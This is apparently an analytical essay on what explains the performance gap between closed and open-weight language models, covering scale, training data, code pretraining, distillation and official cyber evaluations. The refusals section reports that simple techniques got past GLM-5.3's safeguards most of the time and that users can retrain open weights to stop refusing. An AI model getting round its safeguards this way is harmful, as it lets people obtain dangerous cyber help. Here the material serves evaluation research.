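Developers sometimes explain a gap by scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on two open-weight models, reports that the smaller V4-Flash was well behind V4-Pro on tests of knowledge. DeepSeek had expected this, because models with more parameters retain more knowledge from pre-training. V4-Pro was in turn behind Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro on general knowledge. DeepSeek cannot attribute that gap to size with the same confidence, because it knows how it trained Flash and Pro but not how Google trained Gemini.

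Anson Ho makes a broader case for compute in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, his April 2026 essay for Epoch AI. He asks whether a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute could make up the difference by using it more efficiently. The developer could invent better methods, copy its rival's, or train on its rival's outputs. Any of these could close the gap only if it helped the developer with less compute much more than the one with more.

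Ho doubts that inventing better methods would do so. A developer short of compute may take risks on efficient designs, and DeepSeek has produced several. But testing an idea at a useful scale takes compute, and many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

Copying an advance is easier than making it first. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team took seven months to build a similar one from limited public information. By Ho's estimate the team used about half the compute, and its system scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of o1. But a copy still takes time to train, while the leader continues to advance, and the leader can copy in return, particularly from open-weight models.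 MiniMax and Zhipu AI use more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not removed their need for research.

Ho finds distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, the most promising of the three. His evidence includes models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They needed several times less pre-training compute than other models to match them on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude less on MATH, a mathematics test. He is cautious about both figures because they differ so much. He also cites Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so he treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's effect. He tentatively concludes that distillation could make up for a severalfold disadvantage, but probably not a tenfold one.

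The regression slope implies that if a closed model scores 80%, a model trained with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods would be expected to score about 65%. If distillation were equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute, the expected score would rise to about 75%. With the lower slope for large models, the figures would be about 71% without distillation and 77% with it. So even if Ho is right that a tenfold compute disadvantage is hard to offset completely, the remaining gap could be small.

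Ho also writes mostly about a company's whole supply of compute, while Mertens and colleagues measure the compute used in a single training run. A company with more compute can also use it to develop better data and recipes, so compute could be the reason it leads even if its best model has a better recipe and no advantage in scale. The two arguments therefore support each other less than they seem to.

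Ho says that his opinion rests on "pretty limited evidence". He wanted to compare companies' total compute over time but did not have enough data, so he used estimates for individual training runs. Those estimates show the compute gap between Chinese and American developers growing somewhat, while the capability gap stayed roughly constant. He guesses that the gap in total compute did not change much either. He adds that the models trained with the most compute are not always the best, and names Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size.

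## Training experiments and the case for data and recipe

Anyone with enough computing power can obtain a missing score by training the missing model. Suppose a researcher trains two models at the same scale, s, with the same recipe, r, but on different datasets, d₁ and d₂. Then

effect of data = Y(s, d₂, r) − Y(s, d₁, r),

and the researcher can measure both scores on the right. Because the researcher decides which run gets which dataset, the better data cannot come with a bigger budget, better-paid staff or a later release date, as it often does when two companies train the models. A regression can adjust only for the confounders an analyst has recorded, but an experiment also removes the ones nobody thought of. Chance differences between runs remain, and the answer holds only for that scale and that recipe.

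### Two experiments on training data

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) turned this design into a competition between datasets, with everything except the dataset held fixed. They complained that researchers often compared datasets using models that also differed in architecture, learning rate or compute, which left it unclear whether the winning dataset was better.

1. A participant picks one of five scales, from 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion tokens up to 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens.
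2. The participant selects text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web pages, and may add other sources in one of the two tracks.
3. The standard code trains a model on that text, with settings fixed for the scale.
4. The model takes 53 tests.

The team ran 416 experiments to start the competition. Among four well-known public datasets, RefinedWeb did best at the 7-billion-parameter scale, although it came entirely from a web crawl and two of the others added sources such as Wikipedia. That result shows the effect of swapping one whole dataset for another but not the reason for it, because the datasets differ in their filters, sources and text-extraction software. When the team changed only the extraction software, the average over 22 tests rose by at least 2.5 points, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100. Two methods of removing duplicates gave results within 0.2 points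 of each other.

The choice of quality filter mattered most. Among models with 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens, MMLU scores ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of the filter. After a correction for guessing among four answers, those two scores are 0.79 logits apart, which is as much as a tenfold increase in compute would add at the slope Mertens and colleagues estimated. This comparison is rough because their slope comes from a harder version of the test and scores this close to chance can rise abruptly. But filtering alone produced a nine-point difference, which is as large as many of the gaps that people attribute to scale.

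Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens of their best dataset. It scored 64% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 8B, trained with 6.6 times the compute, scored 66%. This is the paper's least controlled result because Meta used its own recipe as well as its own data, so the comparison is confounded like any other between two developers.

Small experiments are useful to a developer only if the winner at a small scale also wins at a large one. Li's team compared ten ways of selecting data at several scales and found that scores at 412 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with scores at 7 billion. The correlation rose to 0.96 at 1.4 billion parameters and 0.98 at 2.8 billion.

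In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prediction more thoroughly. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds for each combination. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave a small model the better average score on ten multiple-choice tests also did so at 1 billion parameters.

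Experiments with 150-million-parameter models predicted the right dataset in about 80% of 300 comparisons, using roughly 2% of the compute of the large runs. That makes them useful to a developer choosing between two datasets, but less reassuring for someone trying to explain a performance gap, because about one in five predictions were wrong after compute increased only about fifty-fold.

Some of the errors are noise. Even at 1 billion parameters, runs that differed only in their random seeds had a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some datasets. Other errors are probably real crossovers, in which one dataset is better for small models and another for large ones. Magnusson and colleagues found it difficult to tell the two apart. Fitting a curve to results from several model sizes could in principle predict a crossover, but none of the eight curve-fitting methods they tried gave better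 decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one small size.

How easily small models could predict the better dataset also varied widely between tests. For ARC-Easy, tiny models could do so with 100,000 times less compute than the large runs. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions beat chance only when they came from partly finished runs of the large models. For two programming tests, predictions improved from near chance to about 80% accuracy when the team measured the probability a small model gave to the correct answer instead of counting right answers. The same change did not help with two mathematics tests.

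Both experiments mainly test whether the ranking of datasets stays the same in larger models. To explain a 15-point gap, an evaluator also needs to know the size of the effect, and a dataset can stay in first place while its lead shrinks from nine points to one. Experiments large enough to measure that lead directly need a lot of compute. DataDecide took about 820,000 H100 hours, equivalent to about eight hours on 100,000 chips, and its largest models used 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP each. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is more than 90,000 times the compute used for one of those models.

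### Code and reasoning in GPT-3.5

One popular explanation of a closed model's ability began as a guess and was later tested by experiment. In December 2022, less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) tried to trace the abilities of the GPT-3.5 models to their sources. According to a reader's summary, *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, they thought the models' complex reasoning probably came from training on program code. The idea is plausible because a program breaks a task into steps that depend on each other, much as a worked solution does.

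Their main example was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained on text and code that reasoned much better than the original GPT-3. But according to the same notes, it was probably not built on the original GPT-3, and OpenAI had also tuned it on instructions. The two models therefore differed in at least two ways besides the code in their training data.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, explain why comparing finished models could not answer the question in their title. Developers of closed models do not disclose their data or settings. Open-weight pairs such as Llama 2 and Code Llama are better documented, but Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so Code Llama saw more text in total as well as more code.

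The first experiments had a similar flaw. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained partly on code with two text-only models, one of them five times as large. The model with code did better on most reasoning tasks, and the paper concluded that code improves general reasoning. Petty and colleagues point out that the model with code had trained on about 42 billion tokens, against about 26.5 billion for the text-only models. Training on nearly 60% more text might have helped even if none of it had been code. The model also had a different number of attention heads (a detail of the architecture) and slightly different optimiser settings.

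*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) varied the share of code in the training data of 4.2-billion-parameter models. Python programs replaced between 0% and 90% of the web text, with five seeds for each mixture. Using up to 50% Python did not hurt performance on language tasks and greatly improved the models' ability to keep track of a changing situation in a short story. The improvement was less clear with a second collection of web text, probably because it already contained some code. The effect of adding code evidently depends on how much code the data already contains, which nobody outside the company knows for a closed model.

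Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0% to 100%. Reasoning in ordinary language was best at 25% code, where it was 3.4% better than with none, a relative gain that would take a score of 40% to 41.4%. Reasoning held up until 75% code and then fell sharply. World knowledge got worse as soon as code was added, by 3.4% at 25% code and by 31% at 75%. Programming improved steadily with every increase in code.

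The order of training mattered more than the proportion of code. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens of mostly text did 8.8% better at reasoning than one trained on 400 billion tokens of text alone. The quality of the code also mattered. In a model trained only on code, replacing a tenth of the code with verified synthetic programs improved language reasoning by 9%. "Code in the training data" can therefore refer to treatments that differ in order, proportion and quality.

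Even the share of code can mean two things. If a developer holds the total number of tokens fixed, more code means less text, and a worse result could come from the missing text. If the developer holds the text fixed and adds code on top, the total grows to

total tokens = text tokens / (1 − share of code),

so a mixture with 50% code takes twice as many tokens, and a better result could come from the longer training. Petty's team ran both versions, with five seeds for each mixture, and trained extra text-only models to match the larger totals of the second. Their models had 374 million parameters.

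In both versions, more code made the models better at arithmetic and at translating sentences into logical formulas. On the harder cases of one translation test, the fitted trend rose about 15 points from no code to all code. When total tokens were fixed, arithmetic performance peaked at 40% to 50% code. But code made the models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, at recognising implied meanings and at general knowledge, such as how many legs a horse has. Across a large collection of multiple-choice tasks, code increased the spread of results and raised the best ones, but the average did not change by a statistically significant amount.

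These experiments confirm part of the hypothesis by showing that some code in the training mix can improve reasoning on tasks unrelated to programming, at least in small models. The best share of code in Aryabumi's experiment, 25%, is also at the top of the range that Liu and colleagues suggested from the records of 92 finished models. This agreement is stronger evidence than either study alone, because experiments and observational studies have different weaknesses.

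Nobody has confirmed that training on code gave GPT-3.5 its ability to reason, because that would require comparing it with a second GPT-3.5 trained without code, which only OpenAI could have made. The models trained on code in these experiments have at most 4.2 billion parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Petty and colleagues warn that experiments on models as small as theirs can't show how code affects abilities that appear only at larger sizes, and GPT-3.5's step-by-step reasoning may be one of those abilities. The measured gains are also modest compared with the improvement they were supposed to explain.

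Even after these experiments, researchers still infer the effect of code from comparisons between existing models. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) compared Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of similar size and found Llama 3 much better at mathematics. It reported that code made up 8% of Llama 2's training data and 17% of Llama 3's, and took the improvement as confirmation that code helps reasoning. But by Li's figures, Llama 3 8B used nearly nine times as much compute as Llama 2 7B, mostly because it trained on far more tokens. The share of code is also in doubt, since Aryabumi and colleagues put Llama 2's at 4.5%. The experiments make it more plausible that code contributed to the gain, but comparing these two models still can't separate the effect of code from the effect of the additional training.

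Researchers are now asking which features of code help. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trains models from five families on altered code, for example with its spacing removed, its comments shuffled or its content rewritten as a flowchart. This narrows the question from the effect of code as a whole to the effect of a specific change, which an experiment can measure.

### The mystery of text-davinci-002

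Commentators attributed one of GPT-3.5's strengths to training on code and one of its oddities to a training method. On 8 November 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture published a post about text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI offered through its API. The model's answers varied far less than those of the original GPT-3. It put nearly all its probability on a few continuations even where many would have been reasonable, a pattern known as mode collapse.

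The post's title named reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the cause. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training rewards the answers that the second model rates highly. This could plausibly narrow a model's output, because once the model finds one highly rated answer, training does little to encourage others.

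Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) assumed that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Its author, janus, learned from several credible sources that this was wrong and added a correction at the top of the post, asking readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever it mentions RLHF. Janus was surprised by the mistake and could not remember how the idea had become "an unquestioned assumption".

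According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on answers written by people and on the model's own highly rated answers. This is a form of supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate good examples. The next version, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF.

A separate notice by the same author, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, adds that the supervised method used the same human feedback data as RLHF. So although the recipe explanation, reinforcement learning, was false, the feedback data could still have caused the collapse. Nothing in the model's answers had distinguished the two explanations.

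A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, and found cases where RLHF made a model's answers more varied. Commenters disputed its conclusions. OpenAI may also have trained the two davinci versions on different data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training method either.

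The correction left the original post's sound observations almost unchanged. Only the stated cause was wrong, and readers had accepted it because it was plausible and they couldn't check it. Explanations of today's closed models have the same weakness. Someone who credits a model's fluent reasoning to "better reinforcement learning" could also be wrong, and might never find out unless the company published a correction.

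### How far small experiments reach

Controlled experiments give reliable results for small models, but the closed models that people want to explain are very large. Which of two datasets is better can change with model size, even within the range that researchers can afford to train. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web pages, code and reference text. They compared FineWeb-Edu, which is filtered for educational pages, with the more general RefinedWeb.

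| Kind of test | Effect of FineWeb-Edu at 240 million | Effect at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | +2.1 points | +2.5 points |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | +5.0 points | −4.4 points |

The benefit for science held at both sizes. On the inference tests, the educational filter helped the small model but hurt the larger one, and this reversal was weaker but still present after instruction tuning. Noise may explain some of it, since Magnusson's team found it hard to tell noise from real crossovers. Fan and colleagues recommend testing a mixture at several scales before relying on it. Outsiders can do this up to a few billion parameters, but not at the size of GPT-5.

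Aryabumi's team also compared three models trained on code at 2.8 billion parameters, and they ranked in much the same order as at 470 million. The team tested different shares of code only at the smaller size because of the cost. According to VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLM's performance at non-coding tasks*, the researchers believe their findings should hold for larger models and longer training. They may be right, but they are extrapolating from a sixfold increase in parameters.

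Training recipes raise the same difficulty, and a small experiment can underestimate or overestimate a method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their small experiments on individual improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They attributed most of the rest to improvements whose value grows with compute, such as the Transformer.

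An invented example shows how a small experiment could miss such a method. Suppose its compute multiplier is

f(C) = 1.25 × (C / 10²⁰)^0.1.

At 10²⁰ FLOP the multiplier is 1.25, which adds 0.08 logits at Mertens's slope and would move a score from 50% to about 52%. If runs with different seeds have a standard deviation of 2 points, two runs would need to differ by more than 5.6 points to stand out from chance, so a researcher comparing one pair would probably not detect the gain. At 10²⁶ FLOP the multiplier is about 5, and the same method would move a score from 50% to about 63%.

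A closed developer that had tested the method at larger scales would know its value, while an academic team that tested it once would have reason to discard it. This possibility favours the recipe explanation of closed models' lead, because weak results in small experiments cannot rule that explanation out. It also makes the explanation harder to test, and it means that scale would explain part of the lead, since the method helps little without the compute.

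### Purchased environments and private data

The best argument that data causes today's gap concerns post-training. According to Lambert, developers after ChatGPT first trained models for conversation, mathematics and simple programming. They now use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks in realistic software environments, and the leading closed developers have begun to extend this to accounting, law and healthcare.

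Programming was an easy field for open developers to enter because GitHub holds vast amounts of public code. No comparable public record shows how accountants close a company's books, so developers have to buy such material or pay experts to create it. The leading American companies can afford to do this first. Lambert expects open models to struggle most in these newer fields, and he thinks people who explain Chinese developers' progress mainly by distillation have overlooked the importance of environments.

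This account fits the scores, which show a less even gap than one might expect if scale were the only difference. Open-weight models come close to the leading models on popular programming benchmarks, for which their developers can buy or build similar environments. They are very far behind on a few unusual tests, such as ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unfamiliar machine-learning tasks). Lambert also finds them less robust in use, for example when a conversation grows long.

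The pattern isn't decisive, because unusual tests may be harder, in which case a larger model would also do best on them. Lambert himself mentions countless other obscure benchmarks on which open models are unexpectedly strong. He also says there is very limited evidence about the new professional fields, partly because such work is hard to test.

Spending on environments is also confounded with spending on compute, because the companies that buy the most environments have the most chips for training models in them. Followers get the same environments later through resale, at a discount. If open-weight models caught up on a skill soon after that, it would fit Lambert's account, but by then their developers would also have had time to train larger models and copy newer methods.

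A cleaner test would give two copies of one open-weight model the same amount of reinforcement learning, one in the purchased environments and one in public ones. If the first copy gained 10 points more, the difference in environments would explain the extra gain. The test still couldn't show whether a closed model's lead came from purchased environments, because that would depend on what its developer had bought, which the training summaries describe only in general terms.

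### Distillation and Olmo 3

Unlike the other candidates, distillation might explain why open-weight models are so close behind. If it has helped them, the closed developers' underlying advantage is larger than the scores suggest. In the example of a closed model at 80% and an open one at 65%, the gap is equivalent to a factor of 9.4 in compute. If training on the closed model's outputs also gave the open developer a gain equivalent to a factor of 4, the closed developer's own scale, data and recipe must together be equivalent to a factor of about 38.

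Anthropic's 2026 accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax is the best-known claim that this has happened. Anson Ho reports in an essay for Epoch AI that MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure he takes from Lambert, that is 100 billion tokens, or 25 times the amount DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

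Anthropic competes with all three companies. Even if the accusation is entirely true, it establishes only that the companies collected the outputs. Measuring how many points the outputs added to their models' scores would require a training run without those outputs.

Some people look for distillation by counting the words and phrases that one model uses unusually often and checking which other models also overuse them. This evidence could suggest that DeepSeek moved from training on OpenAI models' outputs to training on Gemini's. Ho doesn't know how much weight to give it, and he has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on data from DeepSeek. The overlap could have other causes, such as training on web pages full of text written by the same earlier model.

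Ho's severalfold estimate draws partly on the smaller models DeepSeek made from R1, and also on Olmo 3 and OpenAI's mini models. DeepSeek trained its smaller models on written examples, and text is what an API returns. Ho assumes they learned from R1's full probabilities for each token, which an outsider with only API access to a closed model could not obtain. This part of the evidence is therefore more relevant to the accusations than he supposed.

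The R1 students received new training examples as well as a strong teacher, so they are not a controlled experiment on distillation. Part of their gain might have come from any good set of worked solutions. A fairer control would train the same starting model on the same number of solutions written by people or by a weaker model. Ho adds that distilled models may do better on common benchmarks than in general use. He also agrees with Lambert that distillation is unlikely to replace reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

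The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 is a broader test of better data and methods. It beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens and therefore, at equal parameter counts, a sixth of the compute. So some combination of data and recipe reduced the compute needed by at least a factor of six, not counting the compute that went into its teacher models.

That is strong evidence that scale alone doesn't determine scores among open models, but the factor of six reflects the combined effect of the whole pipeline. The Allen Institute chose the text, designed the training stages and used outputs from other models (distillation), and its rivals differed in all of these. Distillation could account for most of the advantage or very little of it.

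Because the Allen Institute publishes its data and code, other researchers could repeat the training with the distilled examples replaced by other text of the same length, and compare the two scores.

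## What evaluators can and cannot conclude

Evaluators can draw useful conclusions from a closed model's scores even if they cannot tell why it leads. The table lists five kinds of claim, starting with the one that needs the least evidence. For each kind, it gives one sentence that the evidence supports and one that overstates the evidence.

| Claim | Supported | Overreaching |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do a task | Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. | Kimi K3 can break into company networks. |
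| One product outscored another on a date | In July 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. | Closed models are twice as good at hacking as open ones. |
| A lag has a given length | On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on the Artificial Analysis index. | Open-weight developers are three months behind closed ones. |
| A factor could account for a gap | At a slope of 0.79, using 9.4 times the compute would produce a gap between 65% and 80%. | The closed developer used 9.4 times as much compute. |
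| A factor did account for a gap | If Z.ai's account is accurate, GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training. | Closed models lead because of better post-training. |

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes jointly ran a simulated attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. But the simulated network had no active defenders, the model started with access to it, and the designers had built in a way through. The institutes therefore limited their conclusion to small, weakly defended systems. The nine failures prove less than the success, because a better prompt or a longer attempt might have worked.

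To compare two products, an evaluator needs to give both the same test and record the versions, settings and date. The ExploitBench scores come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). ExploitBench measures whether models can turn known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Two weeks later, the joint assessment scored GLM-5.2 at 24%. Chance or a change in set-up could explain the difference between GLM-5.2's two scores, which is small compared with GPT-5.5's lead.

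Evaluators who claim a lag should name the index and the models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry names Epoch AI's cyber index and GLM-5.3. A general statement about "open-weight developers" would hide large differences between them. For example, on 3 December Raschka put Amazon Ergo 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

An evaluator who says that a factor could account for a gap needs an estimate of the factor's effect and some reason to think that the models differ in it enough to produce the gap. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) commented that, if true, this could help explain how Chinese developers were narrowing the gap. The caution is appropriate because nobody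 had established that the distillation took place or how much it would have helped.

Evaluators can show that one factor caused a difference only if the others are held fixed, and Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 describes a comparison that comes close. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company announced that "scaling post-training is all we did". GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model, which eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) puts at 700 billion parameters. Neither parameter count nor pre-training data can therefore explain GLM-5.3's gain over GLM-5.2, but the gain could have come from new examples, a better method or more compute in post-training. The comparison also can't explain why GPT-5.5 beats either model.

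### Research goals and the models that suit them

Michaelov and colleagues sort research goals by whether a closed model is sufficient for them. Their conclusions are as follows.

| Goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that something is possible | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Generate solutions that someone can check | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Measure what a model does | Only if the version stays fixed | Sufficient |
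| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate the model from the product | Sufficient |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if the product also returns the information needed, such as probabilities | Sufficient |
| Explain behaviour from internal workings | Not sufficient | Sometimes, but may need training data or code |

A closed model is sufficient for generating solutions, because a computer-checked proof is correct whichever version of a model wrote it. Companies do not currently meet the conditions for the next three goals, so closed models are suitable for those "only in principle".

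The table overstates how well open-weight models let researchers explain why one model outscores another. Michaelov and colleagues count attributing better performance to training data or architecture as explaining behaviour. An open-weight model is enough for this if researchers can vary the factor themselves, for example by training two copies on different examples. But if they compare two finished models whose developers kept the training data private, they cannot determine from the weights which data made the difference.

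Another objection to Michaelov and colleagues' preference for open-weight models is that it leaves out the most capable systems. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at the time. A study of AI hacking that used only open-weight models would have badly underestimated what AI could do.

The objection is right about studies of what the best AI can do, and the table already lists closed models as acceptable evidence that something is possible. It applies much less to studies of causes, because a researcher learns more about the effect of training data from a weaker model with known data than from a stronger one with secret data. A sensible compromise is to report closed models' results as those of a product on a given date and to base explanations on open models. ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review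 system for research on language processing, already tells reviewers not to request closed models as baselines.

### What an average over closed and open models measures

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Islamic law, using 718 items drawn from 38 legal texts. It measured how often the models hallucinated, meaning that they made false or invented statements, such as attributing an opinion to the wrong scholar. The average rate was about 22% for closed models and 36% for open ones. The open group included a model with only 8 billion parameters.

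One weak model can account for much of a difference like this. Suppose the open group has n models, and all but one hallucinate at the closed models' average of 22%. If the remaining model's rate is h, it raises the group's average by

(h − 22) / n percentage points.

The averages depend on which models the researchers chose as well as on how developers trained them. Several of the nine models had rates above 55%. If the small open model's rate were 60%, it would add 7.6 points to the average of a group of five, more than half of the 14-point gap. In a group of three, it would add 12.7 points, nearly the whole gap. Leaving it out would make open models look much better, and adding a small, weak closed model would also narrow the gap.

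Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting each model separately or comparing the best closed model with the best open one. Matching models by size would be better for studying causes, but most developers of closed models do not publish parameter counts. Scoring may also introduce bias, because Elmahjub and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as a judge, and a closed model might give higher scores to answers written in a style like its own.

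They also attribute the models' weak results to training data that contained too little Islamic law. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved only two of the nine models by more than 1%. The models hallucinated at rates of up to 73% on tasks that required exact wording, such as listing the conditions of a contract, but did better on some harder reasoning tasks. This pattern would appear if the texts were missing from the training data, but also if the models had trained on them and could not reproduce them exactly.

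Elmahjub and colleagues recommend training on large legal collections over prompting or instruction tuning, although their experiment varied only the prompt. A better test would be to train one copy of an open-weight model on classical legal texts and another on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. The difference between the two copies' scores would show how much the legal texts helped that model.

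### Refusals and other safety measures

Hallucination rates depend partly on how willing a model is to answer. In an earlier test of Islamic law that Elmahjub and colleagues describe, Gemini declined to answer 90% of the time and made errors 1% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 46% in English, but gave confident wrong answers more often. A ranking by errors alone would favour Gemini, even though it rarely gave an answer.

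Refusal rates on dangerous requests are even harder to interpret as a measure of training. A larger model may be better at recognising a dangerous request, but whether it refuses depends on what its developer wanted. We therefore cannot predict whether the 8-billion-parameter model would raise or lower the open group's average refusal rate.

Refusal rates also depend on which requests evaluators choose. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack step by step. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models tested, though more than the American ones. An average over "open models" would hide these differences.

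For its safety tests, CAISI left the American products' filters on and added none to the Chinese models, because people who run downloaded models would not have such filters. This is a fair comparison of what users encounter, but it can't show that American developers trained their models to refuse more, since a filter rather than the model may have blocked the request. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, so its measured refusal rate applies only to the original weights.

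In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude. To attribute the difference to training, they would also need to test Claude without its filters.

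### How an official evaluator describes a gap

CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a new name, shown on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. GLM-5.3 is the newest open-weight model in NIST's list of CAISI evaluations. The assessment, published on 17 September 2026, covers cyber capabilities. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

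The July report on GLM-5.2 covers more subjects and is carefully worded. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release but lagged behind the leading American models. It found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cyber capabilities to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. These dates imply lags of about six months overall and four months in cyber capabilities, but the report does not give a cause for either lag.

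CAISI's overall rating comes from a statistical model that also leaves causes out. It gives each AI model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fitted this equation to results from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. It then scaled the abilities so that a 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a task, or 2.3 logits.

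Some individual results suggest explanations for the performance gap. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% and GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap of 0.34 logits. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 78.0% and 41.7%, a gap of 1.60 logits.

CAISI called its own test uncontaminated and used the result to challenge Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It did not conclude that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the public test's questions. Contamination could have raised the public score, but the scores could also differ because rewriting a whole program is a different task from repairing one.

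CAISI took unusual care to compare the models' abilities fairly. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check for errors. It used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without it. It tested the American models with their product-level filters disabled. These precautions remove some differences between the products but provide no information about how the models were trained.

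Officials sometimes claim more than the evaluators tested. After CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". He added that his department would preserve the lead by setting standards and driving innovation. CAISI had compared the models, but it had not tested whether government policy affected the gap or could maintain it.

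### When policy needs a cause

For some decisions, it is enough to forecast how long open models will lag behind closed ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI treats the lag in cyber capabilities as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use them before equally capable models become free to download. AISI put the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

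A hospital planning its security updates can use these figures without knowing why open models lag behind closed ones, as long as the causes stay the same. If open developers rely on outputs from closed models and then lose access to them, the lag could grow and the hospital's forecast would be wrong.

Governments that want to change the lag need to know its causes. The effect of American export controls on advanced chips, for example, is

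effect of controls = lag with controls − lag without controls.

Nobody has observed the lag without controls, so a small gap today is not enough to show that the controls failed. If the lag is now six months, the controls may have added five months to a lag that would otherwise have been one month, or they may have added nothing.

In September, Williams (2026), writing for the Washington think tank CSIS, warned in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's strategy of leading through the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Prices, scores and adoption figures could support that warning whatever the cause of the capability gap, but they would not be enough for a government to decide whether to tighten export controls.

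Just Security, an online journal, comes closer to a causal claim when it argues that China's advances in open-weight AI have exposed the limits of a strategy based on controlling access to technology. The advances show that the controls have not kept Chinese developers out of the competition, but not how much stronger those developers would be with unrestricted access to chips.

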